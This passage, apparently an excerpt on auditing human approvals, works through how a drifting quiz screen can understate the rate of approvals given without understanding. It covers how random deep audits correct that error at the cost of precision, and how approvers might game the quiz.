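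Suppose 100 of every 2,000 approvals are given without understanding, a rate of 5%. At first, a screen catches 90 of them and wrongly flags ten others, so the share it flags happens to match the true rate. After a few quarters, it catches only 30 and still wrongly flags ten others. An organisation that relied on the screen alone would report that the rate had fallen from 5% to 2%, even though the true rate had not changed.

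Deep audits of a random sample prevent that mistake because they correct for the screen's current errors, but the saving disappears. With 1,420 screens and 73 deep audits, the margin of error would widen from 2.5 points to 4.6, about the same as the budget would achieve without a screen. Using last quarter's error rates to correct this quarter's screen would be worse, because the estimate would be biased as well as imprecise.

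An approver who knows that a good quiz score rules out a deep audit has a reason to improve the score rather than understand the plan. The organisation can weaken this incentive by changing the quiz questions for every plan, keeping the exact flagging rules private and not rewarding people for passing. It should also continue to deep-audit some of the approvals that look best.
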